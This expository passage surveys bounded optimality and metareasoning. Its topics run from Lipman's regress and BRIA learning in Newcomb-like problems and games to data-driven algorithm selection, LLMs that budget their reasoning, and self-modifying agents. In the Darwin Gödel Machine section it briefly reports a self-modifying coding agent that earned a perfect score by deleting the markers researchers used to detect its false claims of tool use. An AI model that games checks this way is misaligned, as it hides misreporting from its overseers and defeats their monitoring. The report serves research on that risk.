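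Lipman asks whether a list of options can ever be complete, so that it includes every available way of reducing the person's uncertainty about anything on the list. Let U(O) be her uncertainty about a set of options O. Let D(U(O)) be the set of procedures she could use to deal with that uncertainty, including simply acting. A complete set satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

To find a complete set of options, Lipman starts with the actions, adds procedures for choosing among them, then adds procedures for choosing among those, and so on. Even after infinitely many steps, the set may be incomplete. For example, a procedure could carry out one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on forever, so it would not belong to any numbered level. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all of these levels and proves that it eventually reaches a complete set. The proof limits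 how much a single computation can reveal, although the limit can be very large. The person does not go through the levels herself; Lipman uses them only to show that a complete description of her options exists.

Lipman assumes that a person given such a description takes the option that seems best to her, since he sees no other reasonable assumption. This answers the charge that models contradict themselves when they assume that a person with limited rationality chooses the optimal decision procedure.

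However, "optimal" here means best according to the person's own perceptions, which Lipman says may be seriously flawed. Suppose one person thinks the 500-digit number has a 90% chance of being prime and another thinks the chance is 10%. If neither can investigate further, it is optimal in Lipman's sense for the first to take the $100, because the other payment seems to be worth $20, and for the second to take the other payment, which seems to be worth $180.

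Lipman's proof does not construct the complete set or explain where people's perceptions come from, which he considers an important and difficult problem. Even the way someone presents a choice could affect them. He imagines an agent with a table of 45,000 strategies, in which the first is worse than one of the others in every case. The agent will probably notice this if the better strategy is in the second row, but may miss it if it is in row 20,000. A designer therefore can't use the result to find a better program or to decide how long to search for one. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) addresses the related question of what would make it rational to stop thinking about how to decide at the point where people stop in daily life.

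The result also offers little help with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so his agent need not know its choice in advance, which avoids the contradiction. But if the agent always thinks it has a 40% chance of choosing A, option B seems to be worth 0.4, so the agent always chooses A. These choices are optimal by Lipman's standard, which doesn't require the agent to learn even though it makes the same mistake about itself every time.

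### What a BRIA learns from being predicted

If a BRIA faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round, the theorem on guaranteed payoffs requires it to average at least 1/2 in the long run, because A always pays that much. The agent gets nothing when it takes B, because its program has then not chosen A. If it took B in a tenth of all rounds, it would average only 0.45. So it must take A in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

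A hypothesis might recommend B and promise a reward of 1 because the agent is about to choose A. But when the agent tests the hypothesis, it chooses B and receives 0, so the hypothesis's record falls by 1. The contradiction does not arise, because the agent never has to decide what reward B would have given in the rounds when it chose A.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a similar structure. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, the open box always contains 0.1. A predictor has put 0.9 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is never wrong, taking the closed box alone yields 0.9 and taking both yields 0.1. By the same theorem, a BRIA's average reward will be at least 0.9, so it learns to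 take only the closed box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an option by its effects, and it recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. Taking both yields 1 instead of 0.9 if the box is full, and 0.1 instead of 0 if it is empty. A causal decision theorist would object that the BRIA mistakes a correlation for an effect. It compares rewards from rounds in which the box was full with rewards from rounds in which it was empty, and never compares the two options when the contents are the same. She can admit that agents who take one box get more reward, and reply that the predictor rewards agents disposed to choose badly.

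A choice can be followed by bad outcomes without causing them. If someone takes a medicine only on her worst days, feeling ill on those days does not show that the medicine is harmful. But with a perfect predictor, no agent ever receives the payoff of 1 that makes taking both boxes look attractive. The causal decision theorist's argument relies on the payoffs of options the agent did not take, and Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that a theory of choice should rely on them.

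They say that BRIAs generally make the choices recommended by evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by what choosing it indicates about the outcome. The theory requires the probability of each outcome given each choice, and as far as they know, nobody has given a formal account of how to assign these probabilities in problems like Newcomb's. A BRIA does not need them because it learns from the rewards it receives.

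The BRIA's answer also depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor knows the agent's usual choice but not when it will run a test, the agent will get a reward of 1 when it occasionally tests taking both boxes. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises 1 will then be accurate, and the agent will have to follow it more often until the predictor notices the change. The theorem no longer guarantees 0.9, because the closed box may be empty in a round when the agent takes only that box.

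A designer can do better than a BRIA when the agent should keep a secret. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at predicting Alice's strategy. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on low cards but $1 on each high card, because Bob can tell that any hidden card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses 25 cents.

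A designer who wrote Alice's program before the deal would have it hide every card, but a BRIA chooses after seeing the card. Let its reward be 1 minus the loss. A hypothesis that recommends showing low cards and promises 1 for doing so never fails, so the agent's estimates for low cards must rise to 1. If Bob's guesses are easy to predict, other hypotheses prevent the agent from underestimating its rewards for high cards to make up the difference. It therefore learns to show nearly all its low cards and loses about 50 cents a round.

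### When minimising regret lowers the reward

A learner's regret is how much less it earns than the best fixed rule would have earned, and many researchers treat low regret as the goal of learning. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, however, low regret and high reward conflict. Suppose a deterministic agent takes A in a share q of all rounds and so earns q/2 per round on average. With the agent's actual choices held fixed, the rule "always A" would have earned 1/2 per round, and "always B" would have earned q. The agent's regret per round is the larger of 1/2 and q, minus q/2. Regret is lowest only at q = 1/2, where the agent's regret and earnings are both 1/4 per round. An agent that always takes A earns 1/2 per round, but its regret is also 1/2.

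Regret can fall to zero if the agent chooses at random and the environment cannot foresee the result. But Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which minimising regret then leads to the lowest possible reward. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option 1, and suppose the environment knows p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

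1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)·p/4 = 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4.

Option 2 is always at least as good as option 1, and it yields 1/4 + 3p/4. Subtracting the agent's expected reward from this amount gives its expected regret, p²/4.

| p | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

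Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent that minimises regret always chooses option 2 and earns 0.25, though it could earn 0.75 by always choosing option 1. If both options instead pay 1/4 + p/2, every agent has zero regret, whether it earns 0.25 or 0.75, so regret can't be used to rank agents.

Someone who wants to keep regret as a standard could compare the agent's reward with what it would have earned by following a fixed rule all along. By this measure, the best rule earns 0.75, and minimising regret maximises reward. But calculating this regret again requires the outside view, because it depends on how the environment would have treated a different agent. A causal decision theorist might instead defend the original measure, because option 2 gives a higher reward for any given p. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, so it will not persuade anyone who already thinks the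 agent should take both boxes.

A BRIA that does not randomise gets 0.75 here. In each round p is either 0 or 1, so option 1 yields 0.75 whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can safely promise that amount. This advantage disappears if the agent randomises with the same p in every round, because a hypothesis that recommends option 2 can then promise almost 1/4 + 3p/4 and keep its promise in every test. The agent's estimates must rise to that level, but its average reward is p²/4 lower. To avoid overestimating, it has to reduce p to 0, just as an agent that minimises regret would. The BRIA criterion therefore does better than regret in this example only for agents that do not randomise.

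Oesterheld and colleagues point out that to predict a program's random choices, an adversary would need the exact state of the machine and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream, as well as the program's code. They still object to a theory that *requires* agents to randomise, so their criterion ignores the ability to randomise. This makes the criterion more general but sometimes reduces the agent's reward.

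### Games between limited players

In a game, the environment that predicts the agent is another agent. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 0.25 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

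If the players repeat the game a known number of times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Since both will defect in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone, both players defect in every round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate.

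In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman showed that players can cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited. Each player chooses a finite automaton before the game starts, and the automaton plays every round. This resembles bounded optimality with two designers, each of whom wants the best program that her machine can run against the other's choice. The players may choose their automata at random, which avoids the contradiction that arose when the environment could predict a designer with certainty.

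Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the theorem for any positive whole number k. If the number of rounds T is large enough and both limits on the number of states lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of those for mutual cooperation. For example, if a million rounds is enough for the theorem to apply with k = 10, the limits can be anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states, and each player can average at least 0.65.

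Very small automata can cooperate because they cannot count the rounds. An automaton needs about T states to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The theorem also covers automata that are large enough to count, so this cannot be the whole explanation. If the size limits grow exponentially with T, the players defect as they would without limits.

The result depends on how the model treats complexity. In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), each player in an infinitely repeated game wants the automaton with the highest average payoff and, among those that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. If each player's automaton must be optimal at every stage, cooperation cannot be the outcome. This is probably because the states that punish defection are never needed while both players cooperate. Each player would remove them, and the other could then defect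 safely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a different kind of result for BRIAs, which care only about the current round. It is a folk theorem, a result showing that many outcomes of a game are possible. If a pattern of play gives each player more than she can guarantee herself with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will converge to a pattern as close to it as one likes. Conversely, any BRIAs that consider at least the simplest hypotheses will each earn at least the guaranteed amount in the long run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 0.25, so BRIAs can cooperate nearly all the time. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with learners that minimise regret, which always end up defecting.

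Their proof shows how two such agents can keep cooperating. Suppose both always estimate their reward at 0.5 and coordinate through a shared random signal. In 96% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the remaining 4%, one of them tests the hypotheses that predict a reward above 0.5 for it, and the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1 therefore earns only 0.25 in each test, and its record falls by 0.75. Each agent can keep rejecting this hypothesis, even though defecting in an ordinary round would earn the agent 1.

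This construction makes the cooperation look rather artificial. The agents also reject a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.7, because they test it only when the other player defects. In ordinary rounds, it would have kept its promise. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that BRIAs built separately, for instance with the auction, would learn to cooperate.

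The prediction is much more definite for identical agents. Suppose two copies of the same deterministic BRIA always have the same information, so they make the same choices. Cooperating then yields a reward of 0.75 every time, and defecting yields 0.25. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.75 always delivers that reward, so both copies must learn to cooperate in nearly every round. A causal decision theorist would again object that neither copy's choice affects the other's.

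In other games, the folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it gives little guidance. Two BRIAs could also settle into defecting in about 98% of rounds and earn 0.26 each. Neyman's approach leaves many outcomes open too. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, under suitable limits on the automata, the equilibrium payoffs in a long two-player game come to include every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she can secure. But players can secure more in Neyman's theory because they can randomise.

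The difference is large in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Choosing at random gives each player an even chance of winning. If neither player's automaton is exponentially larger than the other's, Neyman's results for long games allow only an even split. A BRIA's guarantee is based only on fixed actions, and an opponent who knows the action can beat heads or tails every time, so the BRIA is guaranteed nothing. The folk theorem therefore allows a pair of BRIAs in which one wins about 99% of rounds, although the other could win half of them by choosing at random.

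## Using learning to find the design

A designer who cannot work out the best program may be able to learn it from examples, and the program she installs may keep learning afterwards, so she does not always have to choose between designing an optimal agent and building one that learns to decide. Russell and Subramanian discussed both kinds of learning and proved a theorem about learning the program from examples.

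### Learning the rules before installing them

The designer had to know each network's quality to find the best sequence of networks for the simulated mail sorter. Suppose she instead has only a pile of letters and their correct postcodes. For each running time up to some maximum, a learning algorithm uses the letters to produce one rule and estimate its quality. She then arranges the rules in a sequence by dynamic programming, as before.

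A learned rule may be worse than the best rule with the same running time, by at most ε. The estimate of its quality may also be wrong, by at most ε_q. According to Theorem 7 of Russell and Subramanian, the resulting program l will, with high probability, satisfy

V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the best possible sequence and replace each rule with the learned rule that has the same running time. The rules finish at the same moments as before, so the agent's action is at most ε worse whenever the deadline comes. Call the new sequence s.
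2. The designer sees only estimates. She may underestimate s by up to ε_q and overestimate another sequence l by up to ε_q.
3. She installs l only if its estimated value is at least as high as that of s. The true value of l is therefore at most 2ε_q lower.

In the earlier example with three rules and an unknown deadline, the best program was worth 0.25. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the learned program is worth at least 0.21.

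Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how many letters the designer needs. To estimate a quality between 0 and 1 to within ε_q, with a failure probability of at most δ_q, she needs about ln(2/δ_q)/(2ε_q²) letters. For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001, this comes to 38,000 letters, or four and a half days of mail at six letters a minute. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take a hundred times as many letters.

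Russell and Subramanian say their bound holds with probability at least 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best sequence and δ is the chance that learning a rule fails. This seems too optimistic. The designer chooses from all n learned rules and is especially likely to choose one that she has overestimated, so all n estimates have to be accurate. The probability that the bound fails can therefore be as high as mδ + nδ_q. With 40 rules, five of them in the best sequence, and δ = δ_q = 0.001, that is 4.5% rather than 1%. The designer can make up for this by reducing δ_q to a tenth, which takes only about 30% more letters.

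A more serious limitation is that the environment has to be stationary, meaning that later letters come from the same distribution as the training letters. Russell and Subramanian call this requirement too restrictive, because an agent's learning may affect the episodes it meets later. For example, if the machine does well, the post office might start sending it the worst handwriting, and the theorem would no longer apply.

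### Choosing an algorithm from data

Theorem 7 covers programs that run a fixed list of rules. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) studies the same problem for families of algorithms in general. The designer does not know the distribution of problems but has a sample of m problems drawn from it. She runs every algorithm in the family on the sample and picks the one with the best average performance.

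If the family is large, some algorithms will do well on the sample by luck. Gupta and Roughgarden show that luck is unlikely to mislead her if

m ≥ c·(H/ε)²·(d + ln(1/δ)),

where performance lies between 0 and H, c is a constant, and d is the family's pseudo-dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm's average on the sample is then within ε of its true average. The one she picks is at most 2ε worse than the best in the family.

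The pseudo-dimension measures how varied the family of algorithms is. It is the size of the largest set of problems for which we can fix pass marks, one per problem, so that for every subset of the problems, some algorithm in the family passes exactly that subset.

For a finite family, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of algorithms. The 8-megabyte chess computer can hold 2^(2^26) programs, so d is at most 2^26, or about 67 million. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2.3 billion sample games would be enough to estimate every program's average score to within 0.1. The number of programs to score is a far bigger obstacle than the number of games. Even for 40-bit programs, estimates accurate to 0.01 take about 165,000 problems, and running every program on every problem would take nearly six years at a billion runs a second. Data can thus replace the designer's knowledge of the distribution,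 but she still has to search for the best program.

The search is much easier for families with a suitable structure. Gupta and Roughgarden's main examples are greedy algorithms, such as the following one for filling a bag with the most valuable items that fit. If item i has value v and size s, the algorithm gives it the score v/s^ρ. It then packs the items in order of score and skips any that no longer fit. Each value of ρ gives a different algorithm. Suppose the bag holds 10 units:

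| Item | Value | Size | Score if ρ = 0 | Score if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| C | 35 | 5 | 35 | 7 |

With ρ = 0, the algorithm packs A, for a total value of 60. With ρ = 1, it packs B and C, for a total of 75. The total jumps from 60 to 75 near ρ = 0.585, where A and B have the same score. The designer therefore can't test a few values of ρ and assume that those in between perform similarly.

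But the designer can calculate the values of ρ at which the result can change. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and the two items in a pair have equal scores for at most one value of ρ. On any one problem, the infinitely many algorithms therefore produce at most 4,951 different results. On 17 problems they produce at most about 84,000 combinations of results, fewer than the 131,072 needed for every pattern of passes and failures, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 16. To find the best algorithm for a sample of 1,000 problems, the designer only has to try about 5 million values of ρ, one from each interval between ties.

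Gupta and Roughgarden apply this reasoning to a US government auction of broadcasting licences, which was expected to raise over $20 billion. The auction used a greedy algorithm that favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. Its designers chose the formula by trial and error, testing it on artificial problems they thought were representative. The theory partly justifies this procedure in hindsight, because a few test problems are enough to choose well from a simple family of greedy algorithms, but it can't show that the artificial problems resembled the real one.

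Some families are more complex. Balcan (2020), in *Data-driven Algorithm Design*, surveys two families of algorithms for sorting n data points into clusters, each controlled by a single number. The pseudo-dimension grows like the logarithm of n for one family and in proportion to n for the other. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, give a general bound for families like these, in which a limited number of boundaries divide the possible settings into regions and performance varies simply within each region. They also note that a designer can add the algorithm with the best known worst-case guarantee to the family without needing a larger sample.

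More recent work extends these bounds to the settings of learning programs. Gupta and Roughgarden had bounded the number of examples needed to choose the step size of gradient descent, which seeks the minimum of a function by repeatedly moving downhill. Their result requires convex, or bowl-shaped, functions, and *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) extends it to non-convex ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, prove bounds for tuning several settings at once. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) addresses the computation needed to find the best settings, rather than the number of examples.

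A program chosen this way performs well from its first decision, as a boundedly optimal program does. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability and is only relative to other programs in the chosen family, all of which may be poor. It also depends on training problems from the right distribution. Balcan reports that tuning an integer programming method on the wrong distribution could make the search dramatically longer.

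### Choosing by problem, or one problem at a time

The designer can also let the program inspect each problem before choosing an algorithm for it, which the mail sorter's fixed sequences did not allow. Gupta and Roughgarden describe SATzilla, a system that chose among seven programs for solving logical puzzles. It measured features of each puzzle, predicted how long each program would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla won numerous medals at a 2007 competition. If there are only a few possible combinations of features, choosing a separate algorithm for each multiplies the pseudo-dimension by at most the number of combinations. However, *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) reports that the general task of selecting the best algorithm is undecidable, which means that no program can always do it correctly.

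If the problems follow no fixed distribution, the designer might keep changing algorithms as new problems arrive. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that this can fail almost completely. In their example, a greedy algorithm with parameter ρ scores 1 on a problem if ρ lies in a narrow interval and close to 0 otherwise. Each new problem has an interval n times narrower than the last, placed at random inside it, where n is the size of the problem. Some value of ρ would score 1 every time, but the designer has at most a 1/n chance of choosing a value that works on the next problem, so the regret is close to the maximum.

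A BRIA would do no better here, but it would still satisfy the BRIA criterion. Over an infinite series of problems, the successful value of ρ has endless random digits, so no finite program contains it. No hypothesis can then accurately promise much more than 1/n on average. The criterion is weaker than low regret in this case because it does not compare the agent with a rule that nobody could have written down in advance.

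Such sequences are unusual. Gupta and Roughgarden show that a learner can keep its regret low if the numbers in each problem contain a little random noise. Balcan describes a more general condition, called dispersion, in which the points where performance changes abruptly do not cluster in one small region. Under this condition, the learner's regret per problem can go to zero.

### Learning which computations to perform

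So far the designer has chosen whole algorithms, but she can also learn a policy for metareasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) treats metareasoning as a decision process whose actions are computations and whose state is the agent's current beliefs about its options. Each computation changes those beliefs and carries a penalty. When the agent stops computing, it receives the expected utility of the option that looks best. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the penalty.

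The earlier agent had to guess a hidden bit using signals that were correct 70% of the time and each reduced its payoff by 0.03. When it had to fix the number of signals in advance, it did best with three. If it can instead decide after each signal whether to read another, a natural policy is to stop when one answer leads the other by a certain number of signals.

| Policy | Average number of signals | Chance of a correct guess | Value |
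|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a lead of 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Always read 3 | 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 |
| Stop at a lead of 2 | 3.4 | 0.845 | 0.741 |
| Stop at a lead of 3 | 6.4 | 0.927 | 0.735 |
| Stop at a lead of 5 | 12.1 | 0.986 | 0.621 |

The best policy stops at a lead of 2, but an agent that looks only one signal ahead will not find that policy. After the first signal, a second can only confirm the leading answer or produce a tie, so by itself it cannot improve the guess. The agent concludes that the signal is worth nothing and stops with a value of 0.670. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the value of a computation also depends on the later computations it makes possible.

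An agent might instead estimate the value of a signal by the value of perfect information, which is what it would gain by learning the answer outright. After one signal, that gain is 0.3. But no single signal reveals the answer, so this agent reads too many signals, stops at a lead of 5 and gets only 0.621.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the fact that the true value of the information lies between these two estimates. Their algorithm learns from experience how to approximate it. In the simplest version of the idea, the agent uses

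(1 − w)·(value looking one step ahead) + w·(value of perfect information)

and learns the weight w. In the example, any w between about 0.10 and 0.19 makes the agent stop at a lead of 2. The designer could find such a weight by simulating a few thousand guesses, without calculating the best policy herself.

Callaway and colleagues report near-optimal results on three increasingly difficult tasks (deciding when to stop, dividing computation among competing options, and planning). Their method was also useful in a simulated emergency when they counted the time spent on metareasoning. That time matters because, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes, finding one optimal computation may take as much effort as performing many ordinary ones, which often give better results. With a learned policy, most of this effort takes place before the agent starts work, as in bounded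 optimality, but the policy may choose badly on problems unlike those it was trained on.

### Language models that decide how long to reason

Researchers now apply the same idea to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Everything these models write takes computation, and they often write much more than an easy question needs. *MetaCtrl* (2026) explains this as a failure of metareasoning, since further reasoning is worthwhile only if its expected benefit justifies the computation it takes. It proposes a separate controller that follows the reasoning and decides, as the work proceeds, how much computation to allow. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata et al., 2024) instead includes the value of computation in the training reward, so the model itself learns to leave out unhelpful steps.

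In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly, or reasoning at length. The reward made each mode worthwhile at a different response length, and each mode had a strict token limit. The average response fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Without further training, the model also used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

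This model learns which of three budgets suits a problem, but the researchers set the budgets. It also has to choose a budget before it starts reasoning, like the agent with the hidden bit, which did worse when it had to fix the number of signals in advance. A controller like MetaCtrl's can react to the reasoning so far, but running the controller also takes computation.

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) instead penalises long responses during training, more heavily on easy problems. The trained model spends 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, compared with 50% for models that use a fixed length. This division is sensible, but the penalty doesn't reflect how much computation a response uses, because a token takes about as much computation on an easy problem as on a hard one. With a uniform penalty per token, a good metareasoner would already write less on easy problems, since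 further steps would hardly improve its answers.

A metareasoner should also consider how much a correct answer is worth. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models dividing a limited number of tokens among several questions respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. These models therefore seem to fall well short of rational metareasoning, even if they can learn to save tokens.

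The choice of computations matters even more for agents that work on one task for a long time. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides what work to do next. In tests with three leading models on four benchmarks, it outperformed the alternatives in every comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of its advantage may come from computing more rather than choosing better.

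These studies aim for bounded optimality, and some state that aim in nearly the same terms, but their evidence is test scores, which do not show how close a model comes to the best program for its hardware. The difficulty Das raised about choosing the set of problems also remains, because a model that has learned when to stop on school mathematics may stop too early on legal questions.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

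An agent could also look for a better design while it is running. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, begins with one program for acting and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what the designer knows about the environment. When the search finds a proof that making a particular change to the code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search.

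The machine has to compare each change with further searching because the first improvement it finds might prevent a better one later. If the axioms are true, it makes a change only when waiting for another would be worse in expectation. This resembles bounded optimality, except that the machine searches for its own design. But someone still has to supply a description of the environment as part of the axioms.

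The machine is also not guaranteed to find an improvement by any particular time, or at all. As with Hutter's algorithm, a search through all possible proofs may take far longer than the agent has. Many useful changes may have no proof. For example, an agent would probably do well to treat remote digits of pi as coin tosses, but nobody has proved that those digits are unpredictable.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts an archive with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. It repeatedly selects an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds that version to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of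 exercises in several programming languages.

The highest test score among many agents usually overstates how good that agent is, just as the mail sorter's designer tended to pick rules she had overestimated. On a test of 200 problems, an agent that can solve half of all such problems will often score several points above or below 50% by chance. A rise of 30 points is too large to be chance, but a difference of two or three points between agents means little.

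Like a BRIA, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests. It gives weak agents further chances because their descendants may turn out well, much as the auction gives unsuccessful hypotheses an allowance. It runs its tests in isolation from the outside world, whereas a BRIA tests its hypotheses in real decisions and may make irreversible mistakes. But it has neither the theorems about long-run reward that come with the BRIA criterion nor the Gödel machine's proofs.

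Testing also rewards whatever the test measures. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims. A designer who scores programs on a sample of problems faces the same risk if the score differs from the utility she cares about.

### When the best program is a learner

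In Theorem 7, all the learning happens before the designer installs the program. But even under bounded optimality, the best program may be one that keeps learning after it is installed. Suppose a mail sorter will handle 100 letters, all in one of two equally likely styles of handwriting. It has one network for each style, and each network correctly sorts 95% of letters in its own style and 60% of those in the other. A program that always uses the same network sorts 77.5 letters correctly on average. If the sorter receives feedback on each letter, a program can try each network on ten letters and then use the one that did better for the rest. This program sorts about 91 letters correctly on average.

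A designer could go further and install a BRIA whose hypotheses are rules she trained on data. The agent would then start with good rules and could learn to stop following them if the mail changed. The long-run guarantees of the BRIA criterion would still hold for the hypotheses on its list. However, running many rules would take time, and the agent might still choose badly at first if their payoffs were random. The designer could therefore no longer claim that it was the best program for the distribution she expected.

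Memory limits this kind of learning. Russell and Subramanian remark that if a learning agent's program is too small, there may be no largely stable configuration that is bounded optimal. The agent then has to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. For instance, a sorter with room for only two networks might meet ten styles of handwriting in a year. It will eventually need to replace whichever two it holds. There is still a best program to install, but it has to include a good way of replacing its own parts.

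Such an agent must consider how long each change will remain useful. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* treats expanding an agent's set of hypotheses as an action that uses resources now and brings benefits over the remaining rounds. If training a new network takes as long as sorting 50 letters, and the network then sorts five more letters in every hundred correctly, training it is worthwhile only if the new style lasts for more than about 1,000 letters.
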